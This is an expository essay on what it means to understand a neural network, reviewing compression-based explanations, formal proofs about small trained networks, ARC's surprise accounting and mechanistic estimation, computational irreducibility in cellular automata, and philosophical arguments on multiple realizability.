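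$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\operatorname{relu}\!\big(\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi)\big)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Apart from a factor that depends on *a* − *b*, the left side is what the units of one frequency contribute to the score of candidate *c*. The right side is highest when *c* is the correct sum. With this formula, one can bound the layer's error for all pairs at once by checking how evenly the angles are spaced, without running the layer on any pair. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven bound was 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues say the gap remains because they do not fully understand how errors in the spacing cancel out.

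The Clock formula explains 98 percent of the variance in this network's scores and the Pizza formula explains 86 percent, although fixed attention should favor the Pizza. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weak response in most units to twice their main frequency. This response adds to the right answer's score when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza fails.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared conflicting explanations of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, such a network outputs the one that results from carrying them out in a row. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had proposed that these networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed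 instead that the network's units sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and proposed an explanation that includes parts of each team's. They then wrote a program that builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates a limit on how far the real network can depart from it. The idealized network handles every pair of rearrangements in the same way, so one forward pass is enough to check them all. On 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and the average proven accuracy was 50.4 percent. A similar program based on cosets proved nothing for any of the networks.

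The average of 50.4 percent is misleading because the program proved an accuracy near 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 percent for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in specific ways. The average for the other 55 was 91.7 percent. The failed proofs had therefore revealed networks the researchers did not yet understand.

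The failed proof does not refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a program. Still, their test was more discriminating than the usual one, which is to alter parts of a network and measure the effect. Stander and colleagues had used the usual test to support the coset explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated those alterations on a network that the explanation cannot fit, the results also favored it.

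### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research nonprofit, supported Gross and colleagues' work but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to rule out every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including coincidences that nobody has reason to expect. ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, in which one assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. People reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which no one has proved. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for one of the networks that find the largest number, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were.

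To compare such explanations, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds up two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it just happen to be true. The second is how surprising the behavior remains given the explanation.

The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. An AND gate outputs "true" if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves that receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. The table adds one observation at a time:

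| Observation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four possible combinations of its inputs. Someone who has noticed that the circuit's final gate is an OR therefore finds each "true" less surprising, and can encode it in about 0.42 bits instead of 1. Someone who sees all the patterns knows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so one input to the OR gate is always true and the gate always outputs "true".

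The pattern of NOT gates is an essential part of the full explanation, but it would seem hardly worth mentioning if we stopped there, because it takes 15 bits to describe and saves only slightly more than 15. A researcher who kept only observations that immediately shorten the description could therefore miss a good explanation whose parts work only in combination.

Surprise accounting has the same form as a two-part code, but it applies to a given mechanism. The shortest description of the circuit's outputs is "always true", which takes fewer than 23 bits but does not explain why this arrangement of gates always outputs true. Similarly, the Clock explains the transformer better than `(a+b)%113` does, even though `(a+b)%113` compresses the transformer's answers better.

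The number of bits also depends on what one expects beforehand. ARC counts 1 bit for the final OR gate because it treats AND and OR as equally likely. If nine out of ten such circuits ended in an OR gate, the same observation would count as only 0.15 bits. For a trained network, it is much less clear what to expect by default.

If a network has memorized a set of facts and no explanation has less total surprise than a lookup table, ARC considers the lookup table good enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, call observations incomprehensible if nobody could compress them. ARC's position seems more sensible for a network that associates "Barack" with "Obama", since the names of presidents follow no rule and listing the association is a reasonable account of what the network learned. According to *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now aims to make estimates from a network's structure that are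 at least as accurate as those from running it on samples.

### The training program as a description of the weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. People who work with networks understand the code and teach it to students, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know feels they understand the weights in the same way.

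A description of a network can be much shorter than its list of weights and still not explain what the network learned. A program that trains the transformer for addition modulo 113 might have 100 lines of 40 characters, or 32,000 bits. This count leaves out the standard software the program uses, much as the 72 bits for `(a+b)%113` leave out Python. The program can generate the training pairs itself, so it needs no added data. Given the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and any other random choices, it reproduces every weight exactly on a machine that always adds numbers in the same order. It is about 200 times shorter than the list of weights, and may well be the shortest description of them that anyone has. But it contains no cosines, and someone reading it would not learn that the network places numbers on circles.

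For a language model, the code, data and seed that produce the weights can be much longer than the weights themselves. The 40 gigabytes of text behind GPT-2 amount to 320 billion bits, about 80 times the roughly 4 billion bits in the smallest model's weights. Ordinary compression would make the text several times shorter, but probably not 80 times, so the weights may be the shortest known exact description of that model.

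Wilkenfeld's version of the thesis can rule out the addition program, because having a kernel includes being able to use it to generate the information one needs, and nobody can carry out thousands of rounds of training in their head. Counting operations, as Gross and colleagues do, also rules the program out as an explanation of a particular sum, because it would have to train the whole network to derive one answer. Under both replies, the number of bits alone no longer decides what counts as an explanation.

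Lillicrap and Kording agree that a description has to be compact to give people a meaningful understanding, but they conclude from this that for now people should try to understand how networks learn instead of what the trained weights do. In their view, someone who has only the architecture and weights can do little except use the network for its original task, while someone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the objective can change them and build something new.

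Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a compact description of many trained networks exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found such rules for Go. Researchers had not readily managed to compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed networks were no easier for people to understand. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the world is full of peculiarities. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, facts that do not follow from a more general rule. Lillicrap and Kording also cite an estimate that people know more than a megabyte of information about their own language, enough to fill about two novels.

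Their doubt applies more to some capacities than to others. A language model needs many separate facts to complete sentences about balloons, and a full account of how it does so may have to list them. But there might be short explanations of how it adds and how it retrieves stored facts. Compression is more promising for explaining these procedures than for explaining everything the network knows.

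### Short descriptions that people cannot read

A famous piece of code from a 1999 video game, *Quake III*, shows how far brevity and clarity can come apart. It estimates 1 divided by the square root of a number, and its central step is

`i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1)`

The step halves a whole number and subtracts the result from a strange constant. A second line then improves the estimate to within about 0.2 percent of the right value. Most programmers don't understand why the code works when they first see it. It works because the bits of a number stored in the usual 32-bit format, when read as a whole number, give a rough measure of the original number's logarithm. Halving a logarithm and reversing its sign gives the logarithm of 1 over the square root, and the constant corrects for the format's layout.

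This explanation is much longer than the code. Someone who sees explanation as compression could reply that it also covers much more, since the same idea gives a quick method for cube roots and works in other number formats. Relative to the number of cases it covers, the explanation may be shorter than the code, as Kitcher's view of explanation as unification would suggest. That reply is reasonable, but it means that one cannot judge the explanation of a single network by its length without also knowing what else it explains.

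Elhage and colleagues' tables are another case in which a longer description is easier to understand. They are far longer than the weights they restate, but each entry relates words the reader knows, while a single weight means little by itself.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a compression, however short, as an explanation only if it helps people understand. This is plausible, but if understanding means having a compression that the mind can use, we still need to know what makes a compression usable, and the number of bits does not settle this. *Compressing Graphs* offers a partial answer by treating what a person understands as a network of connected ideas that the person can compress. On that view, how the parts of a description are connected matters as well as its length.

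Familiarity also matters, because description length depends on the language. The rule for addition takes 72 bits in Python partly because Python has a symbol for remainders. In a language with a single symbol for GPT-2's entire function, a description of GPT-2 would be one symbol long and would explain nothing. Mathematicians have proved that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. This difference hardly matters for a billion bits of data, but a translator can easily be longer than the short rules people want to compare. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore defines description length relative to a background theory. This brings the compression view close to Egan's, because a mathematical function that people already understand takes them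 only a few bits to name.

### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses algorithmic information theory to argue that any explanation simpler than the network it explains must give the wrong output for some input. If "simpler" means shorter than the shortest program that computes the network's function exactly, a length called the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the conclusion follows almost from the definition, because any shorter program must compute a different function.

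The limit leaves plenty of room for good explanations. A network's weights can be far longer than the shortest description of what one wants to explain. The rule `(a+b)%113` is nearly 90,000 times shorter than the transformer's weights and gets every answer right. Errors become unavoidable only after a description has used every regularity. Nobody knows when that would happen for GPT-2, and no general method can determine it, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

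The result does not imply that an explanation's unavoidable errors are common or important. For an average network among those Gross and colleagues trained, the rule "the answer is the largest number" is wrong on roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Writing out the corrections would take about 400,000 bits, compared with 100 million for a full table of answers, so the rule with its corrections is an excellent description by the standard of two-part codes.

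It does not explain the 13,000 mistakes, which the corrections list without giving a reason. Some of them may have one. Gross and colleagues found that the head copies the smallest numbers, those below about 7, less reliably than others, so inputs that contain only such numbers are a likely source of errors. But these are only about 0.01 percent of all inputs, and the networks get 0.08 percent wrong on average, so most of the mistakes must have other causes.

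Someone who wants to know why the network usually succeeds will probably prefer the short rule without the corrections for exceptions. But if they have to decide whether to rely on a medical network, they may mainly need to understand its rare failures, and an explanation that leaves those out to save bits is of little use.

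## Simulating a network and explaining it

People who worry about a medical network's rare failures can run it on many images and look for them. Each run shows exactly what the network does with one image, but little about what it will do with the next. Chirimuuta recalls an extreme case from de Regt and Dennis Dieks, an oracle that predicts every observation correctly although nobody can see how. De Regt and Dieks would not count it as a scientific theory. Similarly, Gao and Ganguli would hesitate to say they understood how the brain produces behavior if the only way to predict that behavior were to simulate the brain down to its ion channels.

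A trained network is less mysterious than the oracle, because anyone with the weights can inspect every step of its computation. But they can't tell what the steps will produce without carrying them out, and for some processes that may be impossible.

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the outcome with much less computation than running the process. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires running all of them or doing an equally large computation, as Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

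Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, black (1) or white (0), that all update at once. A cell's new color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight new colors, and there are 256 rules. In rule 30, for example, the new colors spell out the number 30 in binary:

| Cell and neighbors | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
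|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New color | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single black cell, rule 30 produces these rows:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The middle cell turns white at step 2 because it and both its neighbors were black at step 1. The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any apparent pattern. Finding the middle cell's color after a million steps by applying the rule would require computing about half a trillion cells.

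Even if rule 30 is irreducible, some questions about it can be answered without running it. The white cell just beyond each end of the pattern always turns black, because 001 and 100 both give 1. So after a million steps, the pattern will be 2,000,001 cells wide, with a black cell at each end.

Nobody has proved irreducibility for most of the systems that seem to have it. Wolfram inferred from numerical experiments that most automata with complex behavior are irreducible. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they knew of a proof for only one elementary rule, rule 110. Given a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every computation. But some starting rows are easy to predict, such as a row of all white cells,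 which stays white.

### Wolfram's minimal models

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that trained networks typically rely on irreducible processes and so have no mechanism that anyone could explain. His evidence comes mostly from systems much simpler than networks. In one of these, a "rule array", each cell follows one of two rules at each step, and the choice can vary by cell and by step. Training switches one randomly chosen rule at a time and keeps the switch unless it makes the result worse.

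In one task, the pattern that grows from a single black cell must die out after exactly 50 steps. In another, the array must compute a function that jumps between 0 and 1, where a black cell's position represents a number. Training solved both tasks, the second after 50,000 attempted switches. The arrays it produced look random, and different runs produced very different ones. Wolfram saw no "identifiable mechanism" in them. A person can solve the 50-step task by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place, but training usually doesn't find this solution.

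He found a similar contrast in arrays that compute one cell of rule 30. If *l*, *c* and *r* are the left, center and right cells, the new color is

$$l\oplus c\oplus r\oplus (c\cdot r)$$

where ⊕ is XOR and the product is AND. An array built from this formula is easy to follow. Considerably smaller arrays give the same results, but their layout doesn't reveal how.

Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to do what people want. He thinks people can trace each step of such a process but should not expect a general account of why it works. He allows for an exception because he holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility". The width of rule 30's pattern is a simple example. He considers it an open question whether the pockets in a trained network concern anything people care about.

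The experiments show that a system can learn a task without learning anything that a person readily recognizes. They are weaker evidence that there is nothing to recognize. Wolfram judged the arrays largely by looking at pictures of them, and he expects their behavior to be irreducible but does not prove it. Networks trained on modular multiplication also seemed to have no pattern until someone relabeled the numbers. Some of the apparent disorder may be irrelevant, because Wolfram's training kept switches that made no difference, and these can accumulate. The transformer that adds modulo 113 was trained with weight decay, which removed what it no longer needed, and researchers can describe its mechanism in a few lines of trigonometry.

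### One output and a long text

Computational irreducibility concerns how the work of computing a process's outcome grows with the number of steps, so it hardly applies to a single forward pass. GPT-2 runs every input through the same twelve blocks and then stops, so nobody needs a shortcut to one output. Wolfram compares ordinary feed-forward networks to rule arrays, in which the data pass through each rule only once. He compares only recurrent networks, which repeat the same step, to a rule applied over and over.

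The idea fits long generated texts better. Each token takes another forward pass, and an early token can affect every later one. Wolfram likens this to a tag system, which repeatedly removes symbols from the front of a sequence and adds others at the end, depending on what it removed. Tag systems can behave in extremely complex ways. If GPT-2 continues the letter scene for fifty pages, generating them may be the quickest way to learn whether Helen reads the letter.

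Strictly speaking, GPT-2 is not irreducible even then. Israeli and Goldenfeld treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, which means that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer every question about what the system eventually does. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time. With greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, it must eventually return to a stretch of text it has already read, and from then on it repeats itself. Its behavior is therefore decidable in principle, but there are about 10^4,814 possible stretches, so this doesn't help in practice to predict how a story ends.

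Most of what people want to explain about GPT-2 is difficult because there are so many possible inputs, not because any single run is long. They want to know why its wrong answers are usually valid continuations of the sentence, or how it uses distant words, across passages nobody has tried. General questions like these might have answers even for an irreducible process.

### Automata that become predictable from a distance

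Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such answers by coarse-graining automata, or replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. They divided the row into blocks of equal size, gave each block a single color or symbol, and searched for a new rule that predicts the blocks. They accepted a new rule only if running the original automaton and then summarizing the result gave exactly the same answer as summarizing the starting row and then running the new rule.

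Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including many with complex behavior. One of these, rule 146, makes a cell black if the cell and its neighbors form the pattern 001, 100 or 111, and from most starting rows the result looks random. They grouped its cells in threes and called a group black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbors are black. One step of rule 128 covers three steps of rule 146.

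Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, because the patterns 001 and 100 never produce more than two black cells side by side. Three steps earlier, there must have been nine. Solid black regions therefore shrink by one cell at each end per step, so one can predict exactly when a region of 99 cells will disappear without having to run the rule.

The new rule discards nearly everything else. It counts seven of the eight possible groups as white and ignores all differences among them, although Israeli and Goldenfeld show that replacing one such group with another can change the original automaton's later rows without limit. If each cell of the starting row is black or white at random, one group in 8 is black at first, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse description soon shows almost nothing but white, while the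 original automaton remains as active as before.

Other coarse descriptions keep more of what matters. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair had zero, one or two cars. The resulting three-color automaton still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The grouping mostly loses which of two neighboring cells a car occupies, and someone studying jams doesn't need that detail. However, nobody thought that rule 184 was irreducible.

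The result for rule 110, the one with a proof, is much less impressive. Under rule 110, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If a block counts as black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white after the first step, and the only prediction is that this sequence never comes back. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse-graining trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) later described rule 110 as becoming "a much simpler predictable system", which is literally true but makes the finding sound more useful than it is. Israeli and Goldenfeld's other descriptions of rule 110 keep nearly all the detail, and one of them merges just two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells.

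Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 rules: 30, 45, 106, 154 and their mirror images and color reversals. They did not know whether these rules cannot be coarse-grained or whether their computers were too slow to search large enough blocks, though in their second paper they suspected the latter.

Even so, their work refutes the general claim that an irreducible system has no predictable large-scale behavior. To avoid relying on unproved cases, they describe an automaton in which every cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible because it contains rule 110, but anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. The example is artificial because the letters and digits do not affect each other. Proving that a trained network is irreducible would not show whether a useful part of it can be separated from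 the rest in this way, so researchers would still have to find that out.

A faster way to predict a network's outputs does not always explain its behavior. A second network might imitate the first with a hundredth of the computation, and people could then predict the first network's outputs faster without learning why it produces them.

### Estimating an average without running the network

ARC's work suggests a practical test of whether someone knows more about a network than they could learn by running it. With the same amount of computing, they should be able to estimate its average behavior, such as how often it gives the right answer, more accurately than sampling, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. Halving the error of sampling takes four times as many runs.

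A single ReLU unit shows how an estimate can avoid sampling. Suppose its two inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\operatorname{relu}(3x_1+4x_2)]=\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 1.995$$

With 100 samples, the typical error would be about 0.3. Getting it down to 0.01 would take about 85,000.

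Knowing a network's structure helps most with rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophic output that occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The output then has a probability of one in 10^18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

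ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from a network's structure, and contrasts this with the inductive reasoning behind sampling. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a hundred random inputs all give 1. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator doesn't generalize from those hundred inputs to the rest, so its estimate stays near 0 until someone supplies a structural reason for the 1s. This makes sense as a test of explanations, because an explanation then gets no credit for what people learned by running the network, but it would be a foolish way to decide whether to trust a network.

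ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of its weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. An explanation could meet this standard trivially by stating the average, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The conjecture is not yet fully precise because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

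ARC doesn't expect to avoid running the computation entirely. In one of its examples, a circuit has 100 binary inputs, but only the first 10 affect the output. By chance, the output is 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations of those 10. The explanation states that the other 90 inputs make no difference, and the estimator finds the 49 percent by trying all 1,024 combinations. ARC regards the exact percentage as randomness that nobody can explain. This allows for some of what Wolfram describes, since part of a network's behavior may have no reason beyond the calculation itself, even if an explanation can shorten that calculation.

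ARC says these explanations could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, so people may not be able to read them. An algorithm would read them instead. Erasmus and colleagues could cite this as a clear case of explanation without understanding. De Regt would see it as closer to another oracle, though one that has to derive its answers from the network's structure.

So far, the method works best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of feed-forward layers with random weights. They extended the calculation for the single unit from layer to layer, tracking how the units vary together and how far their values depart from a bell curve. With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computing, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's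 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

They also tested rare outputs in networks with four hidden layers. In the computing time it takes to run a network about 5,700 times, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 percent. A sample of 5,700 runs would almost always miss such an output.

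The only way to learn what a random network will do with a particular input is to compute it, but one can calculate the network's average output without trying any inputs. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that automata can likewise be unpredictable in detail but predictable in summary. But the calculation for networks relies on the weights being random. Training gives the weights structure, and Wu and colleagues expect that finding this structure will probably require a record of the training as well as the finished weights. If so, someone with only the weights could compute every output and still lack what they need to find the explanation.

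### A network with 432 weights

Even small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (2026) describes a collection of trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that ARC published to test how much small size helps. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

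The collection contains recurrent networks and transformers trained on four kinds of task. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and have to give the position of the second-largest. The smallest of the three that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, has 10 weights, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions in which the difference between the network's two output scores is a weighted difference of the inputs. The network always answers correctly in four regions. In the other two, the weights on the two numbers are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000, so the network errs only when the numbers are almost the same.

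This accounts for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. A handful of calculations gives an error rate very close to the measured one, while estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach fails for longer sequences. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC could roughly match sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

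The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Its weights would fit on a single page. ARC's researchers found that two of its units, which they number 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a number *x*, these units change approximately as follows:

$$u_2'=\operatorname{relu}(u_2+u_4)\qquad\qquad u_4'=\operatorname{relu}(x-u_2-u_4)$$

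Both start at 0. For the numbers 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 2.0, they take these values:

| Number read | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2: largest earlier number | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unit 4: how far the new number exceeds it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |

Their sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number is negative. Three more units use these two. One compares the latest number with the largest so far. The other two do the same, but each leaves out a different recent number. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. In the example, leaving out 2.0 gives 1.2, while leaving out any other number still gives 2.0. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. It has 22 hidden units and is right 99 percent of the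 time.

The other 11 units of the trained network remain largely unexplained. Most of them have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those of the hand-built network. The formulas for the five units are also only approximate, and the errors matter more for units that depend on several others. ARC therefore has no good way to derive the 95.3 percent accuracy from the weights. Sampling is a demanding benchmark because 10,000 runs take only about 29 million multiplications and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling for most of the larger networks in the collection. In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC researcher Jacob Hilton still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

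This network supports Wolfram in one respect, because the version people can follow is larger than the one training found, as with his rule arrays. But careful rescaling of the weights did reveal an identifiable mechanism in the five units. ARC's failure so far doesn't show whether the remaining units have a mechanism that is harder to find or work together in a way that has no short description.

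This case does show that the limits of human memory are not the whole problem. A person can look at all 432 weights at once, and a computer can run the network millions of times, but neither has been enough to explain it fully. ARC's standard is admittedly strict. The account of the five units already explains how the network keeps track of the largest number, even though it yields no estimate of accuracy. Among other things, the account doesn't explain why 4.7 percent of the network's answers are wrong.

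### What well-chosen runs can explain

Running a network can help explain its behavior as well as produce samples. If someone replaces "Helen" with "Alice" in the scene with the letter and runs GPT-2 again, they learn how the prediction depends on the name. On Woodward's account, this is part of what an explanation should provide. Climate scientists similarly run a climate model with and without human greenhouse gas emissions. The difference between the runs helps explain the warming, although nobody can follow all of the model's calculations.

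What an experiment on a network reveals depends largely on what the experimenter chooses to change. Suppose someone takes sequences on which the network with 432 weights fails, sets every number in each except the two largest to 0, and finds that the mistakes disappear. This would suggest that the smaller numbers interfere with the answer, which no number of ordinary runs would make obvious. But to think of the experiment, the person must already suspect that the network separates the two largest numbers from the rest. Having the weights does not give them that idea, and changing the weights one at a time would be unlikely to suggest it.

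Such experiments also support general conclusions only by induction. If the change removes the mistakes in 10,000 sequences, it probably removes most of them in others too, but the 10,000 would almost certainly not include an exception that occurs once in a million sequences. A mechanistic estimate could in principle cover the exception, because it starts from the structure that produces it.

But an estimate of the average doesn't explain a particular case. A patient who asks why the mammogram network graded her image as dense would learn little from its error rate, however cleverly someone had derived it. She would learn more if someone reran the network on a few altered versions of her image to find which part had to change for the grade to change.

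## Generalizations that a description of the weights does not state

Suppose we rerun the mammogram network on altered images and find that one bright patch determined the patient's grade. Her doctor may then ask whether similar patches determine other women's grades, and whether next year's replacement network will respond to them too. The first answer would be a generalization about one network's outputs, and the second would be about networks with different weights. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued that a complete description of a system's smallest parts can miss such generalizations.

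### A peg, a phone call and a striped picture

Hilary Putnam published an example in 1975 of a board with a square hole 1 inch wide and a round hole 1 inch across. A rigid cube measuring 15/16 of an inch passes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the cube is narrower than 1 inch but about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, and neither the cube nor the board gives way. One could also deduce from the laws of physics and the position of every atom in the cube and the board that no push will get the cube through the round hole. Putnam thought this deduction either fails to explain the fact or explains it very badly, because it buries the sizes and the rigidity among countless details that make no difference. The geometrical explanation also applies to a cube of any other rigid material, which the list of atomic positions does not cover.

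Jerry Fodor made a similar argument in 1974 about the special sciences (every science except basic physics). Economists have a law that bad money drives out good. The law is about payments, but people pay with coins, strings of shells or signed checks, which have no interesting physical properties in common. A physicist who could predict the motion of every coin and pen would still have no physical term for what all payments share, only a possibly endless list of their physical forms. Philosophers call the ability of one kind of thing to take many physical forms multiple realizability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it was a premise of the most influential argument against early theories that identified mental states with brain states.

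Zenon Pylyshyn applied the idea to behavior in 1984. In his example, a pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone, and dials a 9 and then a 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. The same prediction holds for people who only heard the crash, learned the number from a poster, or dial with the other hand. In a description of nerves and muscles, these would be different events, and nothing would explain why they all end the same way.

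In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett asked when such a pattern is really there and not just a convenience for the observer. He answered that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, even after corrections are added. For example, a picture of 900 dots in black and white stripes takes 900 bits to list in full. If 1 percent of the dots have the wrong color, a short description of the stripes plus about 90 bits of corrections is enough. If 25 percent are wrong, the corrections take about 730 bits, so the short description still saves a little. If a random half are wrong, it saves nothing, and there is no pattern left. Dennett accepted that two observers may settle on different patterns in the same data because one tolerates more errors for a simpler description.

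### What the weights entail

Networks A and B, the two small networks that compute the absolute value, can illustrate what these arguments establish about weights. Reversing the sign of the input never changes either network's output. Someone might claim that the weights do not entail this regularity, that they entail it without stating it, or that it also holds for networks with other weights.

The weights do entail the regularity. In A's formula, replacing *x* with −*x* only swaps the two terms, so the sum stays the same. For any network and set of inputs, the weights determine every output and therefore every regularity in the outputs. Some regularities also require a definition. For example, given a precise criterion for which words can continue a sentence, GPT-2's weights entail that most of its wrong last words could continue the sentence.

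A network's weights entail many regularities that a description of the weights does not state. A reader has to work through two cases to find the symmetry in B, and nobody could work through all the inputs to GPT-2. A reader with unlimited time could confirm any regularity that someone proposed, but would still need to choose which of endlessly many to look for.

Some regularities extend to networks with other weights, and no single network's weights can express these. Networks A and B both compute the absolute value, but nobody could learn from A's weights that B treats 3 and −3 alike. Even a list of the weights of every network built so far to compute the absolute value would leave out the next one. The generalization is trivial in this example, because we chose the networks for computing |*x*| and the symmetry follows. A generalization is more informative if it connects two properties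 with no obvious link, such as a network's training data and its behavior on unrelated tasks.

### Breadth and depth

In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Elliott Sober (1999) defends reductionism against Putnam and Fodor. He describes reductionism as including the theses that physics can explain every single event that the special sciences can explain, and that it can explain every law of those sciences. He thinks the multiple realizability argument refutes neither. The geometrical explanation of the peg covers more cases, while the atomic one gives more detail about a single case. People may prefer breadth or depth, but in his view no objective rule makes the broader explanation better. Even if someone finds the atomic details boring, the deduction from them still explains why this peg did not go through this hole.

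The low-level account is also useful in practice because it can explain what the higher-level account assumes and where it fails. A geometric explanation assumes that the peg is rigid, whereas an account of the atoms can explain why it is rigid and at what temperature it would soften. Similarly, network B's symmetry fails in a 16-bit format, where B returns infinity for 40,000 but the correct 40,000 for −40,000, because it doubles only positive inputs. Someone who knew only that B computes the absolute value would not expect this exception, and would need the details of the computation to explain it.

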